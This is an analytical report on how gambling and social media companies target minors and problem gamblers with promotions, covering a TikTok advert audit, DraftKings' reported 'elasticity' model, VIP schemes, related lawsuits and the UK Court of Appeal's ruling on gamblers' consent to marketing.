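Test accounts let researchers control the user's age, interests and behaviour, but not the advertisers or their adverts. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, an audit released in March 2026, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues ran pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany, one registered as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old. The accounts in each pair shared an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. The team dropped a fourth pair, on politics, because its videos were too hard to classify. Software ran each account for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025, watching, liking and bookmarking videos on the account's topic and skipping the rest.

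TikTok showed the accounts 7,095 videos. An AI model classed 1,346 of them as adverts, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed with it on the type of video about 90% of the time. The audit counted three kinds of advert: formal adverts, which companies pay TikTok to show; disclosed adverts, which a creator or brand has labelled as promotional; and undisclosed adverts, which promote a product without a label and made up more than half of the total. EU law bans adverts based on profiling minors, but its definition of an advert covers only the formal kind.

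The adult accounts received 515 formal adverts and the minors 28, so TikTok did restrict this type. Promotional posts by creators and brands were another matter:

| Minor's interest | Formal adverts | Other promotional videos | Share of these matching the interest | Same topic's share for the other minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 21 | 148 | 92% | 6% |
| Fitness | 0 | 45 | 89% | 5% |
| Gaming | 7 | 44 | 93% | 0% |

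Solarova and colleagues subtract the last column from the one before it to get a "profiling effect", which is 84 to 93 percentage points for the minors. For formal adverts shown to adults, the effect was 10 to 16 points. They conclude that TikTok technically complies with the law on formal adverts while personalising the rest. The conclusion about formal adverts is based on only 28 adverts, and three of the seven shown to the gaming account were about games.

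The second half is well supported but less surprising than it looks from the numbers. An account that likes every beauty video and skips everything else will soon have a feed full of beauty videos, some of which will be promotions. Comparing the promotions with ordinary videos in the same feed would have shown whether TikTok personalised the promotions more.

The distinction hardly matters to the teenager watching, nor would it matter much to someone trying to stop betting whose feed fills up with tipsters. The audit did not cover gambling or alcohol, but an unlabelled post praising a betting app would fall into its largest category. The post would also be missing from TikTok's public library, which lists only paid adverts and posts that their creators have labelled.

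### Why addiction is harder to audit

TikTok and Facebook ask users for their date of birth, and Facebook tells any advertiser the age and sex of the people who saw that advertiser's adverts. Neither platform asks users for a score on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), so an auditor of gambling adverts has to identify people at risk before measuring which adverts they see.

A test account can imitate some of a heavy gambler's behaviour, such as searching for betting tips, watching casino videos to the end and opening the app at 4am, but people who are not heavy gamblers might do the same. It also cannot lose money. Licensed gambling companies generally have to check a customer's identity, so researchers cannot easily open a betting account for an invented person. Test accounts therefore miss adverts targeted using the customer lists that companies upload to Facebook, which are one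 of the main ways heavy gamblers are singled out.

Test accounts are better suited to checking how a platform reacts to a single sign of vulnerability. Researchers could give two accounts the same history of betting videos, then have one follow pages for people who want to stop gambling. If that account then received more betting adverts than the other, it would support FARE's suspicion that seeking help can attract adverts.

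Using people's online behaviour to guess who is at risk would weaken an audit. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) used simulations to show that mistakes in guessed labels can hide a skew in who sees adverts when the skew and the sample are both small. Suppose 50 people in a panel of 1,000 are problem gamblers, and they see 60 betting adverts a month while everyone else sees 20. If auditors flag 100 people who use their phones late at night, and 25 of them are problem gamblers, the flagged group averages 30 adverts and the rest about 21. The audit would then find that the flagged group sees about 1.4 times as many adverts as the rest, although problem gamblers actually see three times as many as everyone else.

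*Where do adults see alcohol marketing?*, a British survey, found that higher-risk drinkers had 16% higher odds than lower-risk drinkers of recalling seeing online pop-up adverts for alcohol in the past month. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 33%, and people who drink a lot may remember alcohol adverts better. A panel that combined a questionnaire with automatic advert collection would not rely on memory, but it would have to be large or deliberately recruit people at risk. For example, if 2% of the participants in Ali and his colleagues' study had been problem gamblers, there would have been two or three of them.

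Even a large panel records only the adverts that won the auction. To find out why they won, researchers would need a log from the platform for each consenting volunteer, listing the gambling and alcohol adverts the person was eligible to see, the estimated action rate for each, and whether the company had used an uploaded list to include or exclude that person. An independent body could join the log to the volunteers' PGSI or AUDIT scores without showing the scores to the platform or advertisers. Researchers could then check whether the platform predicts more deposits from people with higher scores, and whether the 52 gambling companies that uploaded one Australian's details were trying to reach or exclude him. If the platform also switched off optimisation for a random half of the volunteers, comparing the two halves would show how much optimised delivery adds to people's exposure to these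 adverts.

Such a dataset would be dangerous if misused, since it amounts to a list of people with addictions. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann suggest that platforms add a carefully measured amount of random noise to the delivery statistics they publish, which protects individuals. But the noise distorts figures for small groups the most, and problem gamblers are a small group. Giving a few approved researchers secure access to the data would probably work better.

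Existing arrangements for checking what platforms show users are inadequate. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared posts shown to test accounts on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research tools returned months later, by which time some posts had been deleted or made private. The EU requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors worked to a standard from financial auditing, which relies more on inspecting documents and interviewing managers than on testing what users are shown.

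Meta pays an outside firm to review its Variance Reduction System. Meta sends the firm the number of advert views by sex and estimated race, and the firm checks the arithmetic but has no way to confirm that the numbers are right.

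## DraftKings: a model that chose who received promotions

Former employees of DraftKings, an American sports betting and online casino company, have described the model it used to choose who received promotions. Auditors of Facebook and TikTok, by contrast, have to work backwards from the adverts people see. The New York Times published the former employees' accounts on 19 September 2026 in *At DraftKings, AI Targets the Gamblers Likeliest to Lose*. They said the model estimated how much more each customer would lose if DraftKings sent them a promotion, and that the company shelved another model meant to predict problem gambling.

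*DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026) summarises a lawsuit based on the Times article. According to the lawsuit, the Times interviewed more than 40 former employees and reviewed memos, presentations, Slack messages and betting records from experiments on customers.

### How the elasticity score worked

According to the lawsuit, DraftKings began building the model for its online casino in mid-2023 and started on similar models for sports betting around the same time. The casino model used dozens of facts about each customer, including how often they played, their daily account balance and how much they typically lost relative to what they staked. It also used a churn model's estimate of how likely the customer was to stop gambling.

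Data scientists trained the model on past records, and a data analyst named Jayden Butts then tested it on real customers. Every week it used each customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity", the economists' word for how strongly people respond to price changes. A higher score meant that DraftKings expected the customer to lose more for each promotion it offered. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes Butts's summary of what the model predicted: "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" If so, he said, "open the floodgates". Staff labelled customers with below-average scores "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives.

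The lawsuit goes further than Butts's account of a test, alleging that DraftKings sent the "elastic" customers extra emails, texts, app notifications and offers to keep them betting.

Nishar (2026) wrote in *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the company tries to attract bets it thinks will lose. This is slightly misleading for casino games. No model can predict which spin of a slot machine will lose, and DraftKings doesn't need that prediction. If a machine keeps 5% of stakes on average, a customer who stakes an extra $1,000 will lose about $50 of it, so a model that predicts extra stakes also predicts extra losses. In sports betting, a few skilled customers win over the long run, and a model could help a company identify them.

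Two other former employees told the Times that they had warned that this kind of targeting could exploit problem gamblers, and that they were told not to put any protections in place. The Australian study of Facebook adverts could not show whether anyone at the companies had thought about addiction, but if these two former employees are right, someone at DraftKings had, and others decided to go ahead. A written instruction would make their claim much stronger.

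### What DraftKings replied

Lori Kalani, the company's chief responsible gambling officer, told the Times that the tools were no different from those other companies use to attract customers. She also said that customers who lose money are paying for entertainment and "betting within their means".

In November 2026 DraftKings replied to questions from three Democratic members of Congress. It denied targeting customers who were likely to lose, but withheld figures on losses and revenue (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). It also denied that its VIP programme targets problem gamblers, and described safeguards, checks by the staff who look after VIP customers, and limits on its use of AI (Mitic, 2026, *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply*).

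The method is ordinary, as Kalani says. A supermarket solves the same problem when it sends coupons to the shoppers most likely to respond. Casinos have had such tools for years. Axios' *Casinos are using AI for even greater advantage* (2019) described a start-up, Ikasi, whose software predicted who would "spend big — or lose big" so that casinos could offer them the right incentives. But a casino's most responsive customers may include people who cannot stop gambling, whereas a supermarket's are mostly people who like a bargain.

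DraftKings' denial to Congress is harder to reconcile with the reported design. A casino's revenue from its games is the money its customers lose, so a model that picks the customers who will bring in the most extra revenue also picks those who will lose the most extra money, even if nobody at the company thinks of them as "losing bettors". DraftKings could mean that it does not select people because of their past losses, or that it has since changed the system. The figures it withheld would have helped to show which it meant.

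### How uplift can select people at risk

A company's estimate of uplift is the difference between two forecasts:

uplift = expected revenue with the promotion − expected revenue without it

A profit-maximising company sends the promotion whenever the uplift is greater than the cost of the bonus. DraftKings' reported score was similar to uplift, although its staff compared each customer's score with the average.

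Nobody can observe the same customer in the same week both with and without a bonus, but companies can estimate the bonus's effect by sending it to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves. Past records alone can mislead, because if staff had always given bonuses to heavy gamblers, recipients would have lost more than other customers even if the bonuses had no effect.

An invented example shows how this rule can treat people at risk. Suppose an online casino has 1,000 customers and each bonus costs $20.

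| Group | Customers | Uplift per person | Profit per bonus | Profit if everyone in the group gets one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 20 | $150 | $130 | $2,600 |
| Keen players | 180 | $45 | $25 | $4,500 |
| Casual players | 800 | $8 | −$12 | −$9,600 |

The rule sends bonuses to the 200 people in the first two groups, for a profit of $7,100. People at risk make up 2% of customers and 10% of recipients, and account for 37% of the profit. Most recipients are keen players with no gambling problem, so a manager reviewing the list might see nothing wrong with it.

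Now suppose the marketing department can afford only 50 bonuses. It gives them to the customers with the highest uplift, which means all 20 people at risk and 30 of the keen players. People at risk are now 40% of recipients and bring in 78% of the $3,350 profit. The smaller budget has made the targeting worse because a larger share of the bonuses goes to people at risk.

Excluding these 20 people to protect them would cut the company's profit from $7,100 to $4,500 in the first case. In the second, the company could give their bonuses to keen players instead, but profit would still fall from $3,350 to $1,250. A team whose pay depends on this profit has a strong reason not to ask who the 20 people are.

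All of this depends on people at risk having a high uplift, and some may not. Someone who gambles every night whatever the company does might lose $2,000 this month without a bonus and $2,010 with one. His uplift would be only $10, so under the rule he would get no bonus. For him, an uplift model would be less harmful than one that rewarded the biggest spenders.

The calculation may give the opposite result for a person who is trying to stop. Without an offer, she loses nothing. If an offer gives her a one-in-four chance of a relapse that costs her $1,600, her uplift is $400, higher than anyone's in the table. DraftKings' use of a churn score makes this case more worrying, because customers who are trying to stop may have high churn scores.

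DraftKings could find out which pattern is more common among its customers by checking whether those it labelled "elastic" went on to self-exclude more often than those it labelled "inelastic".

### The risk model that DraftKings shelved

A separate team at DraftKings used customer data to predict who might become a problem gambler. One member, Jake Shannin, told the Times that even simple rules did better than guesswork at predicting which customers would eventually need help. The team was due to show its model to company officials, including Kalani, in early 2025, but the meeting was cancelled on the day. Two former employees said that DraftKings had shelved two other attempts to build a similar model.

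Kalani said company leaders had jointly decided against trying to predict which customers would develop a gambling problem. "We evaluated that it wasn't evidence-based," she told the Times, adding that DraftKings considered its existing system a "better methodology".

Published research does not support a claim that broad. *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec* (Murch, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,145 customers of Quebec's state-owned gambling site who completed the PGSI and let the researchers use their account records for the previous year. The best model used 144 measures, including how often people bet and how much their betting varied, and identified those who scored 8 or more on the PGSI with an AUC of 0.83.

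AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problem gambler than to a randomly chosen other customer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. AUC is a better measure here than accuracy, because a model that flags nobody is 98% accurate if 2% of customers are problem gamblers.

A French study found something similar. In *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems based on players' account data*, Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues (2022) reported AUCs of 0.72 to 0.82 for 8,172 people who bet on sports, horse racing or poker. The AUCs for lottery and scratch games were lower, at 0.63 to 0.76.

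These models beat guessing comfortably, but they would still produce a lot of false alarms. Take the 1,000 customers in the example above and suppose that a model has an AUC of 0.83. If the scores of people at risk and of everyone else follow bell curves of the same width, the company could choose between settings roughly like these:

| Setting | People at risk flagged, out of 20 | Other customers flagged, out of 980 | Share of flags that are correct |
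|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: flags more people | 15 | 245 | 6% |
| Strict: flags fewer people | 8 | 49 | 14% |

If a company closed every flagged account, most of the closures would be mistakes at either setting, and many customers would rightly be furious. If Kalani had this use in mind, her doubts are reasonable. But the company could instead just stop sending bonuses to flagged customers. At the strict setting, the 49 people flagged by mistake would each miss a $20 offer at worst, and they may never know about it.

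Even if all 49 were keen players, the company would lose $1,225 in profit on them. It would lose another $1,040 on the eight people it had flagged correctly, which is nearly half the cost of this filter.

Kalani has a better argument about what the studies predicted. The Quebec and French models detected problems that people reported at the time, but Shannin's team wanted to know who would need help later, which is harder to predict. Some researchers have used self-exclusion as the outcome instead of a questionnaire, as Percy, França and colleagues (2016) did with 845 online gamblers in *Predicting online gambling self-exclusion*. Self-exclusion has the advantage of appearing in company records, but many problem gamblers never ask for it, and some people who do may only be annoyed with the company. People who agree to answer a survey about gambling may also differ from other customers.

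These are good reasons for DraftKings to test a risk model before relying on it, but weak reasons to cancel the presentation, particularly since the company was willing to test a forecast of its customers' losses on the customers themselves. That forecast would sometimes have been wrong too, but an error would have cost the company a wasted bonus.

Other companies do use customers' behaviour to look for harm. GameScanner helps gambling companies spot problematic behaviour and change how they treat the customer, according to InGame's *AI Seeks High-Value Players Sportsbooks Need, High-Risk Who Might Need Help*. In a letter to Congress, DraftKings' main rival, FanDuel (2026), said it monitors deposits, withdrawals, increases in stakes and cancelled withdrawals, as well as messages in which customers seem distressed. The letter also describes Real-Time Check-In, a machine-learning tool launched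 in 2025 that compares each deposit with the customer's usual pattern. If a deposit is unusual, FanDuel asks the customer to consider lowering it. If it is many times the predicted amount, the customer must lower it or set a limit.

Real-Time Check-In should help someone whose gambling suddenly gets worse. It is less suited to someone who has deposited $500 every night for a year, because $500 is normal for that person.

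### VIP schemes

Besides using machine learning, these companies run VIP schemes that give selected high-value customers perks and often a personal contact, known as a host or account manager. Jake Pearson, a reporter at the news organisation ProPublica, opened a DraftKings account and bet as a problem gambler might, to see whether the company would notice a gambler in trouble. He lost $10,000 in about ten weeks.

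Pearson went from betting $40 to betting as much as $1,500 on a game. About a week into the test, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night, betting more and more to win back his losses. The next day, DraftKings emailed to invite him to its "VIP Showcase", a tryout for the VIP programme. *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) reported that a responsible gambling message he saw that week was required by law and had nothing to do with how he had been betting. He clicked "I Understand" and carried on. He kept receiving promotions that encouraged him to bet even after he had opted into tools meant to slow him down.

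This was one account, and some people can afford to lose $1,800 in an evening. The test also does not show that the elasticity model influenced the invitation, since a simple rule based on the amount staked could have produced it. But chasing losses is one of the behaviours covered by the PGSI, and although DraftKings had the record of his rising stakes, its checks did not stop it from courting him the next morning.

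FanDuel told Congress that VIP status brings more oversight. Before inviting a customer, it reviews their history, including any notes about responsible gambling and, for former VIPs, why they left the programme. Account managers receive extra training, and their pay does not depend on how much their customers stake or lose. If the claim about pay is accurate, it removes the most obvious reason for a manager to ignore a customer's distress. FanDuel also says, plausibly, that regular conversations can reveal problems that account data would miss.

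In a letter to FanDuel, the lawmakers Blumenthal, Tonko and Foushee (2026) asked eight questions, including whether the company ever coaches VIP managers to build personal relationships to encourage more gambling. FanDuel's reply described its training in spotting problem gambling, but did not answer that question or explain how it decides who receives promotions. The Inquirer (2026) reported that the three lawmakers called its answers "misleading and incomplete". In October they sent questions to DraftKings and five other companies, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Blumenthal Widens VIP Probe to Sportsbooks, Kalshi and Polymarket*.

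### FanDuel and customers who take a break

The day after the Times published its investigation, CBS News ran a story about FanDuel. A former employee told CBS that the company used customer data to find people who were taking a break from gambling and entice them back. He also claimed that it did not cut off problem gamblers. He recalled colleagues saying they knew what they should do but didn't want to slow customers down as they placed bets.

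In its letter, written a month earlier, FanDuel said that it does not contact customers during a timeout or self-exclusion, and that it permanently excludes anyone who reports a gambling problem. The two accounts could both be true. A timeout is a formal request, lasting from three days to a year. Someone who just deletes the app and tries not to think about gambling has made no request, so FanDuel could follow its policy and still send that person a free bet.

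Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, told CBS that problem gamblers are few and that FanDuel offers customers tools to limit their betting and deposits. But a small number of customers can bring in a large share of revenue, as the survey in Connecticut suggested. Limits that customers must set themselves are also least likely to protect people who have not yet admitted to having a problem.

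FanDuel and other companies in a trade association are working on a database for sharing their lists of self-excluded customers. This would close one gap, since a person who self-excludes from FanDuel could otherwise still get offers from its rivals.

### What the lawsuits allege

*Vest v. DraftKings*, the class action over the elasticity model, was filed in federal court in Massachusetts on 30 September 2026. The plaintiff, from West Virginia, wants to represent customers nationwide whom the model flagged or who received promotions because of it. He seeks damages, the return of money customers paid after DraftKings targeted them, and an end to the practice. As of 5 October, no court had ruled on the allegations or allowed the case to proceed as a class action.

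Most of the complaint's claims about the model come from the Times, so the complaint is not a second source for them. The plaintiff adds that he received about 70 messages from DraftKings in roughly 30 days, including offers that arrived when he had gone a few days without betting. The messages do not show what score the model gave him, or whether he had one.

His legal argument rests on DraftKings' privacy notices. Under the heading "Responsible Play", DraftKings says it "may use the information collected about you" to assess whether a customer is playing responsibly. He argues that this was part of the company's agreement with customers, and that DraftKings broke it by using the same information to find people who would keep losing. The weak point is the word "may", which allows DraftKings to run such checks but does not obviously commit it to running them, let alone to using the data for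 nothing else. The case could matter even if that argument fails, because a judge who let it go forward could allow the plaintiff's lawyers to demand the scores and the internal messages about them.

The city of Baltimore had sued DraftKings and FanDuel more than a year earlier, in April 2025. AI Incident Database's *Baltimore Lawsuit Claims FanDuel and DraftKings Algorithms Designed to Create Problem Gamblers* (2026) lists the systems at issue as a personalisation algorithm and a predictive targeting system, and the people harmed as Baltimore residents and people with gambling disorders. A federal court in Maryland issued a document in the case in November 2025. The database added its entry in March 2026 and still describes both the systems and the harm as alleged. The claim in the entry's title, that the algorithms were designed to create problem gamblers, is stronger than the one in *Vest*,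 because a company can profit from customers' existing problems without having designed anything to create them.

Other lawsuits focus more on people than on algorithms. In March 2026 the Public Health Advocacy Institute, a non-profit, sued FanDuel and DraftKings on behalf of a gambler named Thompson, The Inquirer (2026) reported. The complaint says he placed about $18.5 million of bets on FanDuel's app, almost all of them "microbets" on small events within NFL games, and lost about $1.52 million. He also allegedly lost about $336,000 on DraftKings. Popular Information's *New lawsuit alleges DraftKings and FanDuel are digital heroin* describes another gambler, Sage, whose FanDuel host allegedly texted him several times a week with gifts, bonus bets and other perks to keep him betting.

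Kavita Fischer, a psychiatrist from Pennsylvania, has sued DraftKings for negligence and intentionally causing her emotional distress. She alleges that the company kept offering her incentives after she hinted that she was addicted, according to Front Office Sports' *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program ‘Preyed On’ Gambling Addicts*. If a court accepted her account, it would show that a human host can do the same harm as a model. Harm done by a host might also be easier to prove, because the messages show what the customer said and how the company replied, whereas a model's score may need an expert witness to explain it.

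### What regulators can ask for

State regulators can act before these cases are resolved. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and survey how every licensed company uses AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). On 15 October 2026 Louisiana's regulator put off renewing DraftKings' five-year licence and gave it a four-month permit while investigators look into the matter. Ohio's regulators proposed limiting when betting apps can send adverts to users who have opted into responsible gambling tools (Pearson, 2026, *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*).

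Ohio's proposal would help with one problem Pearson found, since his use of those tools had not stopped the promotions. It would do less about the elasticity score, which can pick out people who have never used the tools. To examine the score's role, a regulator would need each customer's weekly scores, the promotions DraftKings sent them and the dates of any later timeout or self-exclusion. It could then check whether customers received more offers in the weeks before they took a timeout or excluded themselves.

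## Sky Betting and Gaming: can a problem gambler consent to marketing?

A former customer of the British gambling company Sky Betting and Gaming sued it for sending him marketing emails without his consent. In January 2025 a High Court judge agreed with him on the ground that his gambling problem had left him unable to consent in the way data protection law requires, which neither side had argued. The Court of Appeal overturned her ruling on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), and its decision is now the law. Some pages still give the opposite impression, such as Direct Message News' *Judge rules sky bets marketing unlawful* (2026), which appeared four months after the reversal but mentions it only in the body of the article.

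The courts call the customer RTM to protect his identity. Bonne Terre is one of two companies behind the Sky Betting name, and both belong to Flutter, which also owns FanDuel.

### What the company knew and what he clicked

RTM reportedly lost more than £45,000 to Sky Betting over about ten years. Legal time limits restrict his claim to the period from 2017 to the end of 2018 or the start of 2019 (UK Human Rights Blog, *Gambling with Consent*, 2025), so much of the loss may fall outside it.

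Direct Message News reports that he received about 1,389 marketing emails across 2017 and 2018, and The Guardian put the number at more than 1,300. The marketing began on 28 July 2017, so he would have received two to three a day. The company reportedly held about 500 pieces of information about him at any one time, updated them constantly, and had tens of thousands more from data brokers. It used this data to predict his behaviour and choose which campaigns to send him. Staff records described him as a high-value customer and, when he stopped logging in, as someone to win back.

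According to press reports, he was spending all his wages on the site, but the company's safeguarding checks never flagged him. The appeal judgment does not include these details. According to the judgment, Sky Betting built its customer profiles mainly from customers' transactions, which a safeguarding check would also need. The trial judge made no finding that the company had grounds to know about his problem. That is compatible with the press reports, because checks that never flagged him would have left no record that anyone knew.

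*Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry* (Christl, 2022) examined how data about gamblers moved between Sky Betting and companies such as TransUnion, Google and Facebook. Christl found that gamblers' profiles included indicators of vulnerability and addictive behaviour, which companies could use to target the most vulnerable people, though this does not show that Sky Betting did so. The campaign group Clean Up Gambling commissioned the research, and the research institute Cracked Labs carried it out with AWO, a data rights agency that later represented RTM.

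The court case depended less on the profile than on a handful of clicks:

| Date | What Sky Betting showed RTM | His response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | A banner saying that using the site meant consenting to cookies, small files that let a website recognise a device | He clicked "accept and close", apparently without opening the cookie policy |
| 26 July 2017 | Probably a box for choosing to receive marketing | The company recorded that he had opted in, but he did not remember doing so |
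| 6 April 2018 | New terms, followed by a new privacy and cookies notice | The company recorded that he ticked all four boxes, but he said he had not read the notice |
| Final step of the same process | A choice between opting out of marketing and keeping his current preferences | The company recorded that he kept them, but he had no memory of this either |

### Why the High Court found no valid consent

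British law bans companies from placing cookies or sending marketing emails without consent, with some exceptions that did not apply here. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", a definition from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the company has to prove that the consent meets all four conditions.

RTM argued that he had opted out of marketing when he opened his account and had never opted back in. Mrs Justice Collins Rice thought he had probably done something to start the emails, but she also assessed the quality of his consent using a three-part test.

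She first considered his state of mind. He had clicked the buttons without thinking about them and had little idea how the company used his behaviour to target him. This could not decide the case alone, because many people accept cookies in the same way. In her view, a person can freely choose not to read a privacy notice and still be bound by the result.

But she doubted that RTM had made a free choice of this kind. She accepted his evidence that gambling had compromised his decisions throughout the period, and she thought he might have paid only as much attention to the marketing choices as he needed to keep gambling.

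The last part of the test concerned evidence. A customer who has to scroll through a notice before ticking a box is much more likely to have decided freely, but she did not think the tick was itself consent. She praised the 2018 process and said the company could reasonably rely on it for most customers. But a well-designed process was not enough if a particular customer challenged his consent and had evidence that he had not been making his own decisions.

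Collins Rice also took the product into account, saying that this marketing could fairly be described as dangerous for a small minority of online gamblers. Sky Betting knew that some of its customers would belong to that minority and that it could never identify all of them. She concluded that the company bore the legal as well as the ethical risk of marketing to them.

The judge described the result as possibly "a fine balance". RTM's consent was not free enough because it came from the same craving that the marketing appealed to. The cookies, emails and profiling were therefore all unlawful. She called the profiling "parasitic", meaning that it depended on the data collection and the marketing and had no separate purpose, so it needed no separate ruling. But several headlines, including the one on Computer Weekly's *High Court* story, presented the word as a condemnation.

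### Why the appeal succeeded

Lord Justice Warby wrote the Court of Appeal's judgment, and the other two judges agreed. He started from the law's definition of consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes that signifies agreement. Consent is therefore something a person does, such as ticking a box, and a company doesn't have to prove what the person was thinking.

The action must still meet the four conditions, but Warby held that these are objective too. Whether consent is specific and unambiguous depends on what the customer did, and whether it is informed depends on what the company told him beforehand. Whether it is freely given depends on the dealings between them and the general nature of their relationship. For example, an employee may have no real choice when an employer asks for consent, whatever the employee feels about it.

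The European cases support him fairly well. In Planet49, a lottery website had ticked the cookie box in advance, so users had to untick it to refuse. In Orange Romania, customers had to fill in an extra form if they did not want a phone company to keep copies of their identity documents. The judges rejected both arrangements because of what the companies had done, without examining any customer's state of mind.

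Warby also thought companies could not comply with the High Court's test. However good its website, a company could always have a customer whose addiction it had no way of knowing about. Sellers of alcohol would face the same problem, and so would any business whose customer had ticked the consent box because a blackmailer told him to.

Collins Rice had accepted that RTM had legal capacity, meaning that the law treated him as able to make his own decisions. She had also accepted that he wanted the marketing and perhaps craved it. Warby said that the law generally holds people with capacity to their unwise and even irrational decisions. He could find no unit for measuring how far someone's autonomy was impaired, and no threshold at which the impairment would invalidate consent. On his approach, vulnerable people with capacity could not dispute their consent on the ground of vulnerability,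 though people who lacked capacity presumably still could dispute theirs.

Warby also rejected a compromise suggested by both Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Under it, a customer's addiction could count against consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. He rejected this because a court would have to investigate the customer's state of mind and then the company's, and the company might have to prove that the customer was not impaired or that it had no reason to suspect impairment. He added that the GDPR expressly tells online services to make checks before relying on a child's consent, which implies that they don't have to do so for adults.

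Sky Betting won on its other grounds too. The Court of Appeal held that the company had no fair chance to answer the High Court's theory and that RTM had most likely ticked a box on 26 July 2017. It also found no evidence that Sky Betting had used cookie data for the emails, contrary to reports such as Insurance Journal's *Sky Betting Illegally Collected Gambler's Data, Court Rules* (2025).

### Comparing the three tests

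The table applies the High Court's test, the compromise and the current law to four customers who all tick the same well-designed box.

| Customer | High Court, overturned | Compromise, rejected | Current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets for fun | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Is addicted, but the company has no sign of it | Probably invalid | Valid | Valid |
| Is addicted, and the betting records make it obvious | Probably invalid | Probably invalid | Valid, though using the data might be unfair |
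| Has told the company about the addiction | Probably invalid | Probably invalid | Open to argument |

The second customer is the hardest to fit into the High Court's approach. He may have hidden his problem from everyone, yet he could win in court years later by describing how he had felt when he clicked. The company could say little in reply, and people who had lost a lot of money would have a reason to remember their clicks that way. It would also be odd for the same craving to invalidate his consent to an email but not his bets, although data protection law does set a higher standard for consent than contract law.

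Warby's complaint that no company could comply is weaker than it seems, because the law sometimes makes businesses pay for harm they could not have prevented, on the theory that whoever profits from a risk should bear its cost. Sky Betting could have treated compensation for a few customers as a cost of sending millions of emails. But Parliament normally decides whether to impose that kind of liability, and a court that read it into the word "consent" would have imposed it on every business that uses a tick box.

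The third customer is hard for the current law to deal with. Suppose a company's own model gives a man a 95% chance of having a gambling disorder, and he ticks the marketing box at 4am after losing his rent. The company has his consent. European guidelines quoted in the judgment say that consent is not free where there is any "inability to exercise free will", which seems to describe him well. Warby conceded that some of the guidance is consistent with considering the individual's state of mind, but thought that the guidance as a whole pointed against doing so.

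He was also too quick to call the compromise impractical. Sky Betting itself proposed the rule, and would have had to follow it. The company had a tactical reason to do so, since the trial judge had not found that it knew about RTM's problem. But a company with a full record of a customer's deposits can readily show a court what that record looked like at the time.

The Court of Appeal was probably right about consent, partly because people give it only at particular moments. RTM ticked his boxes on particular days in 2017 and 2018, but the company kept learning about him with every bet. A rule that applies only at the moment of the click is badly suited to someone whose gambling gets worse six months later, whichever test of consent the judges apply. A duty that applies each time the company uses his data would suit him better.

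### Duties other than consent

Data protection law has such a duty, because companies must process personal data fairly even when they have consent. Warby suggested that marketing might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something was overpowering the customer's will or compromising his ability to choose. Without the words "should have known", a company could protect itself by never looking for signs of harm. He added that a court could consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's code for protecting vulnerable people. If a customer had told the company about such a condition, his tick might also no longer count as unambiguous consent.

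These remarks don't bind later courts, and they may never be tested in RTM's case. His complaints about fairness concern Sky Betting's privacy notices. He says the company promised in them to rely on consent and did not make its various purposes clear. He did not argue that it was unfair to send offers to someone whose records showed a gambling problem.

A judge who did hear that argument would have to decide how much evidence shows that a company "should have known". Risk models like those tested in Quebec and France flag many people who have no gambling problem, so a flag alone would be weak evidence that the company knew a customer was addicted.

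A recent negligence case suggests that customers may struggle to prove that a gambling company knew about their disorder. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a claim by the family of Luke Ashton, a Betfair customer who died by suicide. *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the court refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care. A legal expert quoted in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) thought the ruling narrowed the circumstances in which a company can be held to have known about a customer's disorder. Gambling companies will no doubt cite the case, but it does not settle what fairness requires, because negligence and data protection are separate areas of law.

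Profiling also needs a lawful basis, such as consent or the company's "legitimate interests", which Sky Betting also claimed for its profiling. At the trial, its barrister accepted that a gambling company could not rely on legitimate interests to market to a problem gambler if it had "grounds to know" about the problem. The company's knowledge therefore matters under legitimate interests but not under consent, so a company whose records suggest that a customer has a gambling problem has a reason to rely on consent. The customer can withdraw consent at any time, which helps people who have decided to stop and can bring themselves to change the setting.

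RTM relies on several other data protection principles. Purpose limitation means a company may use data only for the purposes for which it collected them. Sky Betting needs a record of each bet to pay out winnings, but the parties would dispute whether it may also use that record to work out which offer will bring him back. Data minimisation means holding no more data than the purpose requires, and a judge might well ask why an email about football needs 500 pieces of information. Both principles protect casual customers and people at risk equally, because neither depends on addiction.

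His argument about health data could make more difference. He says his records revealed a gambling addiction, or at least problem gambling with mental health implications, and so belonged to a special category of data with stricter conditions. If he is right, a gambling company could not treat a list of late-night deposits as ordinary sales data once it pointed to an addiction. But safeguarding teams use the same deposits to find people who need help, so they would have to meet the stricter conditions too.

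### The cookie reprimand

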